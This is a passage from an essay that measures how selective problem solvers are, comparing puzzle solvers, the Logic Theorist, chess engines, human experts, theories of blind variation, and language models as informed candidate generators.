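| M = 1 | 181,440 |
| O = 0 as well | 20,160 |
| S = 9 as well | 2,520 |
| R = 8 as well | 360 |
| N = E + 1 as well | 60 |

The solver scores 19.8 bits if we count only the last two candidates, E = 5 and E = 6. But the solver also considers and rejects O = 1, S = 8, N = E and R = 9 during the derivation. Counting these as candidates lowers the score to about 18 bits.

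The derivation is therefore generate-and-test too, as a follower of Simon could say, but its candidates are much bigger than single assignments. Rejecting S = 8 rules out 2,520 assignments at once, for a reason that applies to all of them, whereas adding up one wrong assignment rules out only that one. The derivation isn't always worth the trouble, though, because a computer can check all 1,814,400 assignments in seconds.

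### The Logic Theorist

Brute force takes more computation when the candidates are proofs. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the axioms of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and then 52 of the book's theorems to prove, one at a time. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each, and could use every theorem it had already proved to prove later ones.

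The brute-force alternative starts from the axioms and writes down everything that follows in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon named it the British Museum algorithm because they thought it about as sensible as putting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books. They estimated that it would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. If each try takes equally long, the difference between five minutes and a hundred years is 23 bits.

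Much of the saving came from working backwards. Suppose the program has the axiom that *p* implies (*q* or *p*) and must prove that *r* implies (*r* or *r*). A blind generator would try one expression after another for *p* and *q*, but comparing the first letters of the two formulas shows that *p* must become *r*. The program also looked for stored theorems that resembled the target in simple ways, such as the number of different variables, and attempted substitutions in only about a tenth of them.

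The program still tried subproblems that it could not solve. In one run, it had to prove that *p* implies *p*. This would follow from *p* itself, so the program tried to prove *p*, which was impossible because *p* could be any statement, true or false. Later it used a stored theorem, that *p* implies (*p* or *p*). It then only needed to show that (*p* or *p*) implies *p*, which is an axiom.

Newell and colleagues also varied what the program had in memory. One theorem took about ten seconds when all the earlier theorems were available, and fifteen minutes when the program had only the axioms and one helpful theorem. It failed with only the axioms. The ten-second proof needed only one step because earlier runs had already found the other steps, so counting only the search for this theorem would leave out those runs. But having more theorems could slow the program down. Another theorem took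 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory and about 15 with just one of them, because the others led to many dead ends.

They used the program to criticise the old dispute over whether problem solving is trial and error or insight. They pointed out that the amount of trial and error an observer sees depends on how much of its record the program prints. In their account, a solver approaches a problem "meaningfully" if it can confine the search to a smaller part of the space or try likely candidates early. This verbal definition of selectivity is easy to meet, since both Dev's memory and Ben's algebra satisfy it.

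### Thinking aloud

Newell and colleagues designed the Logic Theorist to prove theorems and did not fit it to records of people solving problems. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, was meant to be closer to human thinking and relied on means-ends analysis. The programmers supplied a table that linked each kind of difference from the goal to the operations that might remove it. For example, if the current formula had an "and" where the goal had an "or", the table listed the rules that change one into the other.

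In 1961, Newell and Simon compared the program's record with what a student said while thinking aloud about the same logic problem. The two often took up the same goals in the same order. But at one point the student decided that an earlier rule should have applied to only half of the formula and went back to correct the mistake, while the program had no way of reviewing a finished step.

Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) follows another student through the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D = 5. Nine letters and nine digits remain, which makes 362,880 possible assignments. Newell and Simon divided about twenty minutes of the student's talk into a little over two hundred states of knowledge. Comparing the two numbers gives about 11 bits, but they count different things. Most of the student's states were facts rather than assignments, such as the fact that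 R is odd, which follows because R is the last digit of L + L plus a 1 carried from the previous column. The student did search, with false starts and returns to earlier points, but mostly among partial descriptions of the answer.

### Chess players and chess programs

Chess is the best-measured case, because people and programs of similar strength have played it using very different methods. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players, from amateurs to grandmasters, to think aloud about unfamiliar positions. He reports in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (first published in Dutch in 1946) that grandmasters chose better moves than strong club players but didn't look at many more positions or much further ahead. They typically mentioned a few dozen moves, seldom more than a hundred.

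Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at the other extreme. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. If Kasparov considered a hundred positions for a move, the machine searched about 2^28 times as many, which makes him about 28 bits more selective. He lost the match by only one point, 3.5 to 2.5.

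Deep Blue searched only a small fraction of the possible lines of play, so IBM's web page *Deep Blue* is misleading when it credits the victory to "brute force computing power". A chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so there are 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, ways to play the next twelve half-moves (six by each side). Deep Blue could search slightly deeper than that in three minutes while examining far fewer positions. A uniform tree twelve half-moves deep with 23 billion positions would have about seven moves at each turn instead of thirty.

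Much of the saving comes from alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level and starts to examine another. The first reply to it wins White's queen. Black may have even better replies, but the search can skip them because the second move is already worse than the first. The method discards many positions for a reason and still gives the same result as a full search. It would cut 30¹² final positions to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion, if the best moves always came first, but would save nothing if the worst moves did.

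Deep Blue also searched unevenly on purpose. Campbell and colleagues gave up about two half-moves of guaranteed depth so that the machine could follow forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further. After it lost to Kasparov in 1996, they decided that it searched well enough and worked mostly on how it judged positions. The new chips used over 8,000 features to do this.

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced those handmade features with a neural network that learned from games against itself. For any position, the network estimates the likely result and how promising each move is, and the search concentrates on the promising moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs.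 At a minute a move, AlphaZero examined 4.8 million positions per move and Stockfish 4.2 billion, a difference of nearly 10 bits. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and lost none.

The 4.8 million doesn't include training, in which AlphaZero played 44 million games with 800 simulations for each move. Even at an average of only fifty half-moves per game, that would be about 1.8 trillion simulations. Silver and colleagues call its selective approach arguably more "human-like", which is a fair description of how it chooses a move, but the network developed its good judgement through an enormous amount of trial.

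Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the explicit search. They had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move in every position from ten million Lichess games, spending a twentieth of a second per move. They then trained a network to predict these 15.3 billion values. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score. It earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

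The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and barely one in a hundred of them had a starting position that appeared in its training data, so it is not a lookup table. However, it scored all forced wins alike and had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another and never finish the game. To prevent this, when the network's top five moves all looked like near-certain wins, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. Stockfish helped only when the game already seemed won, so its help can't explain how the network reached those positions.

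| Player | Positions examined for one move | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | Usually a few dozen | Years of play and study |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 23 billion in three minutes | Evaluation tuned by its designers |
| Stockfish, 2017 | About 4.2 billion in one minute | Evaluation tuned by people and computers |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | About 4.8 million in one minute | 44 million games against itself |
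| Ruoss and colleagues' network | About 30, one for each legal move | 24 years' worth of computing by Stockfish |

Deep Blue examined nearly a billion times as many positions per move as the system in the last row, but much of the search now happens during training instead of during the game. It is also unclear what happens inside the network, whose many layers might carry out something like a search.

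Explicit search still helps. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's rating was 1,992 when it used only its network's estimates of who would win, and 2,470 with 400 simulations a move. The best engines have combined networks with search. Stockfish now uses a small, fast network to judge positions and still searches vast numbers of them, while Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, uses a larger network and a smaller search. Networks without search have also continued to improve. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes one that finds the only move to save a position by building a *fortress*, a defence that the stronger side can't break. Fortresses are hard for search programs because looking further ahead only shows more moves that achieve nothing.

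### Do experts search less?

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues, found that better players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and among users of a mobile app. This challenged the view, encouraged by De Groot's results, that experts see more and search less. The players tried to get four pieces in a row on a board of four by nine squares. This game is simple enough to model but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. The researchers measured planning depth by fitting a search program to each player's moves.

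The two findings conflict less than they seem to. De Groot counted the moves that a few chess players mentioned, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depth from a model that reproduced people's choices. A player can also plan further ahead without examining more positions if they know which lines to drop, as experts may. On an empty board of 36 squares, there are 42,840 ways to play three pieces and about 45 million ways to play five, so a player who examines a hundred positions scores about 9 bits at the shallower depth and 19 at the deeper one.

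Beginners, on the other hand, search very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to estimate, before playing, how likely the first player was to win new variations on games such as noughts and crosses. A model that searches only one move ahead and simulates about six games accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's estimates. An expert model that searches about five moves ahead accounted for 65 per cent, although it evaluated roughly 500 times as many positions. Examining few candidates is therefore a sign of skill only if the answer is good. The beginners' estimates were reasonably good, but some way from the results of perfect play.

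How deeply people plan also depends on the problem. In the experiment in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people planned routes to collect gems in puzzles that required looking one to eight steps ahead. Their first plans best matched those of a program that looked exactly as far ahead as each puzzle required. A small search on an easy problem is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would handle a hard one.

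### Reasoning by constraints

The forum post *Reasoning is not search* uses one of the author's own chess games to argue that people don't think as these programs do. The author, playing Black with little time left, was attacking the white king along a file that White was about to block with a bishop. Black needed a rook move that opened a second line of attack at once. Most rook moves allowed White to give check with the queen and then block the file. Three did not, but one of them let White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop. The author chose one of the other two, sacrificed the rook, and gave mate five moves later. The author was struck by how little tree search this involved, since most of the work was finding conditions that a good move had to satisfy.

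One reader objected that this doesn't prove the point, because a program with alpha-beta pruning and a good rule for choosing which moves to examine first would hardly have to search either. The author answered that people narrow the search by using structure that is specific to a problem and may be entirely new, and that programs examine orders of magnitude more positions than people do, even with pruning.

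The objection is partly right. In an ordinary position, even perfect ordering leaves about 1.5 billion final positions at a depth of twelve half-moves, so a program that relies on pruning alone still examines far more positions than a person does. But most of Black's moves in this game were checks, to which White had few legal replies, so a perfectly ordered search would be tiny there. The author replies by asking where the ordering comes from. This is better than the original argument, because a program that always examined the right move first would already have most of what we wanted to explain.

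The author's account also contains more search than the title suggests. The player has to look at White's replies to know that most rook moves allow the queen check. The author then compares the three remaining moves and rejects one because of what White could do next. The constraint removes a whole group of candidates for one reason, like the rejection of S = 8 in Dudeney's puzzle, but the player had to look ahead to find it.

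According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that the post quotes, constraint algorithms can often handle much larger problems than general search algorithms. But constraint algorithms usually search too. They try a value, work out what it rules out, and back up if no options remain. So the quotation supports using constraints to guide a search, but it doesn't show that reasoning with constraints is different from search. The post's author also wrote the account a couple of months after the game and may have forgotten moves that led nowhere.

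### Gödel's letter

In a letter of March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how far cleverness can shorten a search in general. He imagined a machine that takes a logical formula and a number *n* and decides whether the formula has a proof *n* symbols long. Brute force can do this by checking every string of *n* symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with *n*. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100.

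Gödel asked how slowly the number of steps needed for the hardest formula of each length could grow with the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to *n*, or even to *n*², he thought the consequences would be enormous. A mathematician could choose an *n* so large that a longer proof would be of no practical use, then let the machine answer yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would only need to choose the axioms. Von Neumann was seriously ill and died the following February, and no reply is known.

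The letter contains an early form of the problem now called P versus NP, which is still open. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If P equals NP, every problem with a fast test for candidate solutions can also be solved without trying the candidates one by one. One example is deciding whether a sum puzzle like SEND + MORE = MONEY has a solution, which David Eppstein proved in 1987 to be as hard as any problem in NP if we allow number systems with any number of digits.

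A proof that P equals NP might not give anyone a usable method, since a method whose number of steps grows as *n*¹⁰⁰ is too slow to use in practice. It also would not show that a fast method reasons, because the method might be a long calculation whose steps nobody could interpret as reasons for the answer.

If P and NP are different, as most experts believe, no method is fast on every case of these hard problems, but a method can still be much faster than brute force. In one standard problem, *n* variables, each true or false, have to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Brute force needs up to 2ⁿ tries. In 2011, Timon Hertli showed that a randomised method needs only about 1.308ⁿ steps. That number still grows exponentially, but for a hundred variables it is about 61 bits smaller than the brute-force limit. Individual cases, such as Dudeney's puzzle, can also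 be much easier than the worst ones.

Gödel's letter also asked about testing whether a number is prime. The obvious method is to divide it by every number from 2 up to its square root, which soon becomes impractical as the number gets longer. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Their method can prove that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors.

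## Judging how the candidates were produced

Cleo and the Logic Theorist needed relatively few tries because both used information about the problem to choose their candidates. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that such information always comes from earlier trial and error, and that the only way to go beyond it is to try things blindly.

### Campbell on blind variation

Campbell's 1960 article *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* argues that every real gain in knowledge comes from producing variations blindly and keeping the ones that work. Shortcuts such as eyesight or a good rule of thumb let us skip part of this trial and error, but they contain knowledge that we or our ancestors gained in the same way. Campbell adds that they still include some blind search whenever they operate.

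A solver who already knows which candidate will succeed has nothing to discover. One who knows only roughly where to look can go straight to the right area, but then has to guess because their knowledge can't narrow the search any further.

A search can follow a regular pattern and still be blind in Campbell's sense. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a circle is blind because it turns in the same way whether or not there is a plane to find. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's best-known defender, quotes two of Campbell's conditions. The variations must not depend on the circumstances in which the solver produces them, and the correct one must be no more likely to turn up at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than any particular wrong one. Campbell's article also has a third condition,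 that a new try must not use the direction of the last error. Ana meets all three, since she would start with 1 and 99 whatever the difference was, but Cleo breaks the third.

Campbell would answer that Cleo already knew that pairs nearer the middle are closer together, and that after two tries this left her with only nine pairs, among which she had to guess. But she didn't have to guess. Each step towards the middle reduces the difference by 2, and her second pair, 35 and 65, differed by 30, so she could have worked out that she needed to go back exactly three steps. If she did, her third pair was not a guess, and she still learned something new. Campbell could reply that she only deduced it from what she already knew, but then "real gain in knowledge" excludes everything that anyone has ever deduced. His claim is much more plausible for discoveries about the world than for puzzles and proofs.

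He applied the same reasoning to the Logic Theorist, which preferred steps that made a formula more like its target. In passages quoted by *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), Campbell calls such heuristics "partial truths". They represent knowledge that somebody already had, so they cannot explain why the program found something new. They also rule out roundabout proofs that begin by making the formulas less alike. The post, a reply to a reader who thought Campbell counted any fallible heuristic as blind, argues that the heuristic narrows the space and that only the search inside the narrowed space is blind. This reading fits Campbell's text better, because he contrasts applying what is already known with the blind search that must follow.

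Part of the trouble is that "blind" has several meanings. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three. *Random* variation makes every candidate equally likely. *Undirected* variation, the biologists' sense, allows some candidates to be likelier than others, but never because they would be useful. The presence of an antibiotic, for instance, doesn't make bacteria produce more resistance mutations. *Unjustified* variation, the term Campbell later preferred, means only that the solver doesn't know in advance whether the candidate will work.

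Campbell's claim is nearly always true if "blind" means unjustified, but then anyone who has to check an answer counts as blind, however well informed the guess. The claim is much stronger if "blind" means undirected, and Kronfeldner argues that it is then false of scientists, because trying to solve a particular problem makes useful hypotheses more likely to occur to them.

### Simonton's formula

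Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, tries to settle the matter with definitions. He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the initial probability that the person will produce the idea. The second, *u*, is its utility, or how well it turns out to work. The third, *v*, is how much the person already knows about that utility. Sightedness, the opposite of blindness, is

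*s* = *puv*,

and creativity is

*c* = (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*).

An idea is fully sighted if it comes to mind at once, it works, and the person who had it knew it would work. An idea is creative if it is unlikely, works, and surprises the person who had it.

An idea that was unlikely to occur to anyone (*p* = 0.1), works well (*u* = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) has a creativity score of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and a sightedness score of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045. An idea that was as likely as not to occur (*p* = 0.5), works perfectly (*u* = 1) and began as the same sort of hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25, on both measures, so an idea can be somewhat creative and somewhat sighted at once.

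| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely idea, informed hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| Likelier idea, informed hunch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dev's remembered answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The right pair, drawn from a hat | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

The last two rows apply the formulas to the number puzzle. Simonton sets *v* at a quarter when one of four options has to work, so each pair in the hat has a *v* of one in fifty. The lucky draw therefore scores nearly 1 for creativity. Simonton accepts such results and says that only a very valuable accidental discovery can score 1. But this means that his "creativity" doesn't measure how well anyone thought. Ben scores zero because he had derived 68 before he wrote it down and so knew that it would work. A defender could say that Ben's creative idea was to add the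 sum to the difference, which has its own *p*, *u* and *v*. That seems right, but the scores then depend on which step the judge calls the idea.

The formulas also rule out highly creative ideas that are highly sighted by definition, because *p* and *v* raise the sightedness score and lower the creativity score. Simonton admits that this can look like a tautology. He replies that blind ideas vary a lot in creativity while sighted ones all score low, but this also follows from the definitions.

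The most useful part for a judge is *v*, and Simonton shows why with a coin. A woman habitually calls heads, and somebody has loaded the coin towards heads without telling her. She is nearly always right. Without *v*, she would count as sighted, although she knows nothing about the coin. Suppose a second woman calls heads because she has watched the coin land. Her record is the same, but she would have called tails if the coin had been loaded the other way. So a generator is informed if it favours good candidates *because* they are good, and we can test this by asking whether it would have favoured different candidates if those had been the good ones.

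### Dennett's regress

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a conclusion much like Campbell's by asking what an explanation of intelligence requires. His essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981), argues that psychology, whose job is to explain intelligence, cannot do so by putting a clever little man at the controls of the brain, because someone then has to explain the little man. The explanation must eventually reach parts that need no intelligence.

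Darwin explained the design of living things without assuming foresight, since neither mutation nor natural selection needs it. Thorndike's law of effect, that animals repeat actions which bring a reward, also needs no foresight, because it works mechanically on responses that can start out arbitrary. Behaviourists could not explain everything by this law because they applied it only to outward behaviour. To fix this, Dennett proposes adding an "inner environment", a part of the brain that tests possible actions before the animal performs them.

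He then argues that all genuine learning must work like this. Suppose a chess program has a better design in the morning than it had the evening before. Some information picked out the new design from all the others. If a programmer supplied it, the program didn't redesign itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the program was following a plan, and we have to explain where the plan came from. The remaining possibility is that something arbitrary contributed, from inside the program or outside it. The program can then be expected to improve only if its old design can reject bad contributions, which is generate-and-test. If the generator is selective, it became so through evolution or learning, both of which involve an earlier round of generate-and-test.

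In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett turned this into a tower with four levels. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, have fixed behaviour, and natural selection tests it by killing some of them. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that work, as Morgan's terrier did at the gate. Popperian creatures can try an action in their heads first, which, in Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Sultan may have been doing this when he looked at the blocked end of a bamboo tube and put it down. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have worked out, above all language. Someone who reads Ben's trick in a textbook gets the result of other people's search without repeating the search.

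Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds a kind of creature that doesn't fit the pattern. He calls it Humean, after David Hume's account of how ideas that occur together come to prompt each other. Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before their food arrived, and came to respond to the bell as they did to food. They learned that the bell predicted food, without trying several responses and discarding the ones that failed. This kind of learning is extremely common, and even a worm with 302 neurons can do it. In the survey of invertebrates that Godfrey-Smith uses, the animals that learn by trial and error are a subset of those that learn by association.

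He also points out that the two are hard to separate. If a rat presses a lever, gets food and presses it again, we can say that reward strengthened the pressing or that the rat learned to expect food after pressing. Even so, the bell case is still a problem for the tower. It also exposes a weakness in Dennett's argument about learning, which treats whatever arrives from outside as arbitrary material for the learner to sort. The order in which the bell and the food arrive already contains the information the dog needs.

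Dennett can reply that natural selection built the dog's ability to learn associations, and he is surely right. But that means the trials took place among the dog's ancestors, and the dog itself is not making any.

### Trial now or trial long ago

The same reply applies to every kind of thinking, so the regress argument, if sound, shows only that thinking arose from trial, not that it still works by trial. A locksmith may have ruined a hundred blanks before making a good mould, but a key from that mould fits the lock the first time. Likewise, whoever first added the sum to the difference may have found the trick by luck, but Ben can use it today without testing candidate answers.

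Writers on Campbell's side often say as much. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* grants that people with a practical problem don't normally try things at random. They have expectations from earlier trial and error. Elsewhere, the site explains that Campbell called such knowledge a *vicarious selector*. It rejects bad candidates in the head before they are tried in the world, so new trials no longer have to be blind.

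To show that thinking *is* trial, we would need Campbell's stronger claim that every shortcut includes a blind search while it operates, which Dennett does not establish. He grants that many sophisticated programs follow a fixed procedure and test nothing, and his argument covers only systems that change their own design. He leaves open where the selection happens and how often. He also says that we cannot tell by simple inspection whether Einstein's insights were new inventions or the late effects of earlier ones, and that little depends on the answer. That is true for his purpose, but the answer matters a great deal when judging a solver, because a solver who is only applying old discoveries may be unable to handle a really new problem.

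Dennett later offered a way to think about the division of labour in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001). He imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a monster called Spakesheare, who writes a play, *Spamlet*. If the text was already in the monster's memory, Frankenstein is the author, and we would hardly think otherwise if the monster had only run a spell-checker over it. At the other extreme, most of the work is Spakesheare's, because Frankenstein gives the monster a stock of memories and a desire to write, and the monster searches those memories, combines them, criticises the results and starts again.

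Dennett borrows Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, each a million characters long and written with a set of a hundred characters. Picking out one book takes about 6.6 million bits, on the measure that gave Cleo 4.1. Roughly a hundred million books differ from *Spamlet* by a single typing error, so correcting one error takes about 27 bits. The first figure overstates what a playwright has to do, because many other books would be good plays too, but the comparison still shows how little the spell-checker adds.

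We therefore have to find out case by case how much trial a piece of thinking contains. Dennett doesn't believe Picasso's boast that he found without searching, because he has seen an exhibition with dozens of Picasso's variations on a single theme. Simonton studied the 45 numbered sketches for *Guernica* and asked people to arrange the figures in them by how far they had progressed towards the finished painting. The results suggested that Picasso often moved away from the final version, as in an abandoned sketch of a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took such detours as evidence of blind variation.

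Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, disagrees. Drawing the mother may have shown Picasso what effect she would have and changed what he wanted from the next sketch. In natural selection, many variants compete under the same conditions. Picasso made his sketches one after another, and each changed the standard for later ones, so he was never choosing among rival variants. Even a sketch that looks like a detour could have followed directly from his thinking. Gabora adds that selection explains improvement only if the variants arise more or less at random. If knowledge shapes the ideas, then the knowledge explains the improvement. In her view, creative people succeed by thinking of a few possibilities intelligently rather than many blindly.

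Gabora's point about changing standards applies to paintings, and probably to theories and designs. It doesn't apply to the number puzzle, because Cleo needs a difference of 36 however many pairs she tries. The point about credit is too strong. Cleo's knowledge explains why she needed only three pairs, but she still had to reject two of them. Gabora's argument does work against the comparison with evolution, and Simonton now says that he was wrong to call Campbell's theory Darwinian and to equate blind with random. But this doesn't refute generate-and-test, which needs neither a population nor random variation.

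### Moving the test into the generator

In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving* (1986), Thomas Dietterich and James Bennett proposed a mechanism by which trial-and-error search can turn into search guided by knowledge. A solver starts with a generator that uses very little knowledge and a test that rejects most of what it produces. The solver then builds one of the test's conditions into the generator, which from then on produces only candidates that meet that condition.

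The eight queens puzzle makes this easy to measure. The task is to put eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a column, a row or a diagonal. There are 92 solutions. A generator that puts the queens on any eight of the 64 squares can produce 4,426,165,368 boards. But since no two queens can share a column, each column must hold exactly one. If we build that into the generator, each queen has a choice of eight squares, and there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, boards. If we also build in the rule that no two can share a row, the first queen can take any of eight rows, the second any of the remaining seven and so on, which leaves 8 × 7 × … × 1, or 40,320, boards.

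| What the generator guarantees | Boards it can produce | Boards per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Eight queens on different squares | 4,426,165,368 | About 48 million |
| One queen in each column | 16,777,216 | About 182,000 |
| One queen in each column and each row | 40,320 | About 438 |

The column restriction contributes 8.0 bits and the row restriction another 8.7. Unlike a heuristic, neither can mislead the search, because both exclude only boards that the test would have rejected anyway. The test now has to check only the diagonals, which contribute the last 8.8 bits.

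A solver for the eight queens puzzle can also build the rules into how it generates candidates. A program that fills the columns from left to right and checks each new queen against the earlier ones finds all 92 solutions after trying 15,720 individual placements. If the generator builds in every rule, nothing is left to test. Someone who knows the right recipe can simply write down the rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7, 5, and similar recipes exist for every larger board.

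None of this shows that the program reasons. A program that goes through the 40,320 boards in order searches just as blindly as one that goes through all four billion, only in a smaller space. The programmer worked out why each column needs exactly one queen, so a judge who counted only the program's tries would wrongly credit the program with the 16.7-bit reduction in the search space. If the program itself had discovered that boards with two queens in a column always fail, and had changed its generator to exclude them, it would deserve the credit.

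Changing the problem can help show whether a solver understands the reason for a rule or only follows it. Suppose the new task is to place as many bishops as possible with none attacking another. Bishops move only diagonally, so a column can hold several of them, and the board has room for 14. A solver who understood why queens need separate columns will drop the one-per-column rule, while a generator that merely contains the rule will stop at eight.

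### How people come up with options

People also carry over old rules when they generate candidates. Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman argue in *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019) that people usually consider only a few of the countless things they could do, and that these tend to be generally likely and generally good. In nine experiments with nearly four thousand people, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) then tested where these candidates come from. Participants learned what various options were worth in one setting, then had to choose in another, where the old values no longer mattered.

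Options that had been valuable before still came to mind more readily, but people chose among them largely by what mattered in the new setting. The generator and the test therefore used different information. The generator relied on a stored average of past success, which takes little effort to consult, and people saved careful evaluation for a short list. For example, you might think of steak because you usually enjoy it, then reject it because you have just had a tooth out.

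Mistakes reveal how someone came up with their options. A person who generates options out of habit keeps proposing the ones that used to be valuable, even when their old values conflict with the new ones. If the old and new values agree, we cannot tell whether an option came to mind out of habit or because it suited the occasion.

In *Take the First*, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) showed handball players video clips of attacks, froze the picture and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players named options in the order they thought of them, and the earlier ones tended to be better. Campbell's definition of blindness requires the right candidate to be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, so at the level of whole moves these players were not blind. Campbell would say that years of practice had informed them. The experiment is consistent with that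 explanation, which concerns the source of their skill and does not change the finding.

### Language models as generators

A language model produces its answer a piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The choice is random but informed, because training shaped the probabilities, whereas Ana's generator goes through candidates in order without any information about which are likely to be right.

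The information comes first from text that people wrote. Training adjusts the model whenever it predicts the next piece of text badly, so the base model comes to favour whatever people tend to write in a given context. Most of that text has already been through selection, since people seldom publish what they discard. In Dennett's terms, the model starts at the Gregorian level, with the results of much searching by others. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. This is a form of test incorporation, although it moves the information into the generator by repeated trial, whereas the queens programmer did so by argument.

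We can measure how informed a generator is on a particular problem by comparing its chance of producing a correct candidate, *P*, with the chance *P*₀ for a blind draw from the same space:

log₂(*P*/*P*₀).

For the queens, this again gives 8.0 and 8.7 bits. On Ana's puzzle, a blind draw succeeds one time in fifty. A current model would be right almost every time, so it scores the full 5.6 bits, as Dev's memory does.

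Such a score can mislead for two reasons. First, the model learned from what people write, so it can give a common mistake a higher probability than an uncommon truth. If a puzzle closely resembles a famous one but has a small change that alters the answer, the model may still rate the famous answer as most probable, much as old favourites came to mind first for the people in Morris and Phillips's experiments. Second, the score's reliability depends on the problem, and can be very high for school algebra but very low for a question that nobody has written about.

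The test with the loaded coin also applies here. If the difference in the puzzle changes from 36 to 38, the right answer changes to 31 and 69. If the model's probabilities shift to the new answer, and keep doing so for numbers unlikely to have appeared together in its training text, then the generator is using the numbers in the question and not just repeating a familiar answer. It may be using them as Ben did, or it may be running through pairs internally and writing down only the one that works.

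## Judging what was done with failed candidates

A solver that runs through pairs, internally or on paper, can forget a failed pair and perhaps try it again. It can cross the pair off, as Ana does by working in order. Or it can use the failure to rule out pairs that it hasn't tried. When Cleo saw that 25 and 75 were too far apart, she knew that the 24 pairs earlier in the order were also too far apart.

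### What a failure is worth

Suppose exactly one of *N* equally likely candidates is right. A solver who forgets every failure and draws at random has a 1 in *N* chance on each try, so the search takes *N* tries on average. A solver who crosses failures off is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the *N*th, so the average is (*N* + 1)/2. If each failure halves the number of remaining candidates, as when someone guesses a number and is told "higher" or "lower", the search takes about log₂ *N* tries, because that is how many times *N* can be halved before one candidate is left.

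| What the solver does with a failure | Expected tries | With a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets it | *N* | 1,000,000 |
| Crosses it off | (*N* + 1)/2 | 500,000.5 |
| Uses it to rule out half of what remains | About log₂ *N* | About 20 |

Remembering every failed candidate only halves the work, which counts as one bit on the measure of selectivity used for Cleo. Going from half a million tries to twenty reduces the work by a factor of 25,000, and all of that reduction comes from rejecting untried candidates.

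Forgetting can also be hard to spot. A solver that draws blindly from a million candidates has about a 61 per cent chance of making its first thousand draws without a repeat, so a short record with no repeats is poor evidence that the solver remembered anything.

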